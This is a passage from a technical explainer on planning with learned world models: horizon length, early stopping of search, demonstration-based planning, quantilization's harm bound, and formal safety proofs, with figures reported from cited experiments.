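$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \left(V^* - \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_\pi\right) + 2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\lvert V_\pi-\hat V_\pi\rvert .$$

The first term is the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best policy the restriction allows, and the second is twice the largest model error that remains. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and the largest error is 3, so an unrestricted planner could lose up to 6. If a restriction reduces the largest error to 0.5 and the best remaining policy is worth 8, the planner can lose at most 3. If the best remaining policy is worth only 3, the planner loses at least 7, which is more than the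 unrestricted planner could lose.

The experiments showed this trade-off. In the random worlds, intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best factor rose as the model learned from more data. Forcing the planner to take some random actions had nearly the same effect as shortening its horizon. In a third test, the researchers varied the size of the network that chose actions for a simulated lunar lander. Larger networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual environment.

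Later work tried to adjust the horizon to the model. *POMRL* (2022) found again that the best horizon gets longer with more data, and that a correct prior also lengthens it. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the software learns how large the accumulated errors get around each state and looks fewer steps ahead where they are large. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared against, but it needs real results to learn the errors from.

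Long horizons are risky partly because the model uses each prediction as input for the next. *HaM-World* (2026) explains that if the predicted differences between plans shrink slightly at each step, the shrinkage can compound until different plans seem to lead to nearly the same state. The planner then has little basis for choosing between them.

But a planner with a short horizon can also miss the way to the goal. A robot may have to move away from its target to get around a wall, and a five-step prediction then makes the right move look bad. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner given only the first observation succeeded in 23% of episodes with a five-step horizon and 36% with thirty steps. Replanning after every step raised these rates to 30% and 52%. In these tests, the short horizon lowered the success rate overall, although predicting thirty steps took six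 times as much computation.

Adding an estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon can make a short plan less short-sighted. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the planner adds such an estimate to the rewards it predicts within the horizon. In one simulated task, a horizon of five steps did much better than one step, and nine steps eventually did no better than five. The estimate can be too optimistic, as happened with Younger's planners. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a variant for language models, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a limited horizon and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term effects.

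### Stopping the search early

Stopping early helps if the search finds good plans first and overrated ones later. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose a stopping round for each task, then applied it to the test problems. On Wall and Cube, this did as well as stopping at the round that turned out to be best, but on TwoRoom it was no better than the full search. Choosing the round requires real results, and the right round for one task may be wrong for another.

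In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied only the amount of search for a single decision on PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 adjustments of the plan, the robot succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials, respectively. In one trial, eight adjustments lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. All the differences came from one of eight scenes, so this is weak evidence that longer searches generally hurt performance.

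Stopping much too early does far more harm. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a search of 320 predictions with the usual 9,000. The table gives success rates for JEPA-WM when the robot executed one plan without replanning, and the share of episodes in which at least one candidate from the final round would have succeeded.

| Task | Small search | Full search | Some final candidate succeeds, small | Some final candidate succeeds, full |
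|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 62% | 77% | 90% | 92% |
| PushT | 13% | 67% | 26% | 69% |
| Wall | 27% | 74% | 36% | 84% |

On PushT and Wall, the small search usually failed to find any working plan. On PointMaze, it nearly always found one but often chose a plan that didn't work. Replanning closed most of the gap on PointMaze, where the small search then reached 90% and the full search 91%. On PushT, even with replanning, the small search reached only 36%, compared with 68% for the full search.

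The improvement on Wall is consistent with Tian and colleagues' results. They used a different version of the model, and their search also improved for its first 11 rounds, each with 300 samples. A search of five rounds with 64 samples can be too short even if a search of thirty rounds with 300 samples is too long.

A search can also improve without running longer. Jia and colleagues changed CEM to reuse some of its elites and return the sequence with the lowest predicted cost across all rounds. On 96 PushT tasks, successes rose from 62 to 71 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 78 with JEPA-WM. Most of the remaining failures were search failures, which a shorter search would be unlikely to fix.

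Stopping early saves computation even where it doesn't improve the plans. The main stopping rule in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) saved 6% to 27% of the rounds on TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher.

### Staying close to demonstrations

To keep its search from drifting towards unfamiliar plans, a planner could choose only among excerpts from the recordings.

Zhang and Li tested how well a model ranks such excerpts. They executed 64 of them from each starting position and scored the model's first choice on a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is as bad as a random pick. JEPA-WM's first choice scored 0.31 on PointMaze, 0.27 on PushT and 0.05 on Wall. When it ranked candidates from the last round of a small CEM search, its first choice scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.38. Part of the difference arises because the final candidates resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank.

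On a Metaworld task in which a robot arm has to reach around a wall, the excerpts scored 1.99, much worse than random. In 26% of episodes, at least one excerpt would have succeeded, but the model never ranked a successful one first. A planner limited to familiar plans can therefore still fail if the model ranks them badly. Jia and colleagues' method of averaging demonstrations solved 127 of 168 Metaworld tasks. It avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's ranking.

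### Choosing at random among the best

These methods don't limit how much more often the planner makes a harmful choice than the demonstrators did. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), provides such a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a researcher, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

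A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution $P$ over plans, such as the plans that careful people would carry out. It ranks them by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. Ignoring ties, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) resolves in its exact definition, the probability of choosing plan $x$ is

$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

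No plan is therefore more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(x)\ge 0$ is the harm that plan $x$ does, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{E_P[c]}{q} .$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one in 100,000 plans from the trusted distribution breaks the robot, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's plans does. The worst case occurs when all the harmful plans have estimates in the top 1%. The bound holds even if no one knows which plans are harmful or why the model overrates them.

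The bound also applies to overestimates, so a small average error is useful. In an earlier example, a model valued 8,999 plans correctly but gave a worthless one the highest estimate, so a planner that maximized the estimate always chose it. With $q = 0.01$ and all the plans equally likely, a quantilizer draws from the top 90 and chooses the worthless plan one time in 90. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one.

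Choosing from a short list of plans gives the same protection. Suppose the planner draws 100 plans from the trusted distribution and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen plan does at most 100 times the harm of a single draw, because it can't do more harm than all 100 plans together. This comes closest to a firm choosing among ordinary projects. With 9,000 draws, the limit rises to 9,000 times the harm of a single draw. CEM has no such limit, because it doesn't draw its candidates from a trusted distribution.

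The guarantee applies to whole plans. If the planner instead quantilizes each of 25 steps separately, the factors multiply, and with $q = 0.01$ their product is $10^{50}$. Even $q = 0.9$ at each step gives a factor of about 14.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Recordings of people's plans show only roughly what that distribution is like. If 10,000 recorded plans did no damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could multiply that rate by 100, to 3%. A network that imitates the recordings may also produce harmful plans more often than the people it imitates.

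### Good plans that nobody has tried

How much value quantilization gives up depends on the errors it avoids. The next table compares two ways of choosing among 9,000 plans, using the earlier example in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one.

| Errors | True value of the plan with the highest estimate | Average true value of a random plan from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
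| Normal | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The planner gives up 0.8 for protection it doesn't need when errors are normally distributed. If they are heavy-tailed, it gains 0.9, because most plans in the top 1% are better than the one with the highest estimate.

The table assumes that the good plans are already among the trusted ones. If a new and much better method appears in only one in a million trusted plans, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will use it at most once in 10,000 decisions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects this kind of limit to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of a system's planning equally. The paper doubts that the benefit would justify this loss. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilization is the best choice if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that plain imitation is preferable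 otherwise.

Whether a free search is worth the risk also depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose the quantilizer's usual plan is worth 1, and a free search proposes a new plan that is worth 3 if it works and nothing if it fails. The free search is better on average if its plans work more than a third of the time. If a failure damages the robot and counts as −20, they have to work more than 91% of the time. In Zhang and Li's experiments, single plans from the full search worked between 62% and 77% of the time. At that rate, limiting the search would make sense only if a failure damaged the robot.

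### A proof about a plan inside the model

A planner could search freely and then accept only plans that someone can formally prove safe. A proof that uses the world model establishes what would happen if the model were right. It can cover every starting position within a given range, which testing a few simulated runs can't do, and it rules out mistakes in the calculation. But if the model has the wrong step size, like the one trained on the flawed Wall recordings, a valid proof could show that the dot passes through the door when it actually hits the wall.

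How much the proof adds depends on how the plan was found. Suppose the model allows a proof for every plan that works, but also for 10 in every 9,000 plans that fail. An engineer who hasn't consulted the model proposes a plan with a 50% chance of working. If the proof succeeds, that chance rises to 99.9%. Now suppose a planner searches the same model through 9,001 plans, of which only one works. It finds proofs for eleven plans. If it picks one of those plans at random, the chance that it works is 9%.

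The proof is informative about the real robot only if the planner has a limit on the model's error. If the model's probabilities for each step are wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state the plan could reach, a plan that never fails in the model has at most an $H\delta$ chance of failing in reality over $H$ steps. For 25 steps and $\delta = 0.001$, that is 2.5%. This limit on the chance of failure holds however long the planner searched, but only if $\delta$ covers the states the search leads to.
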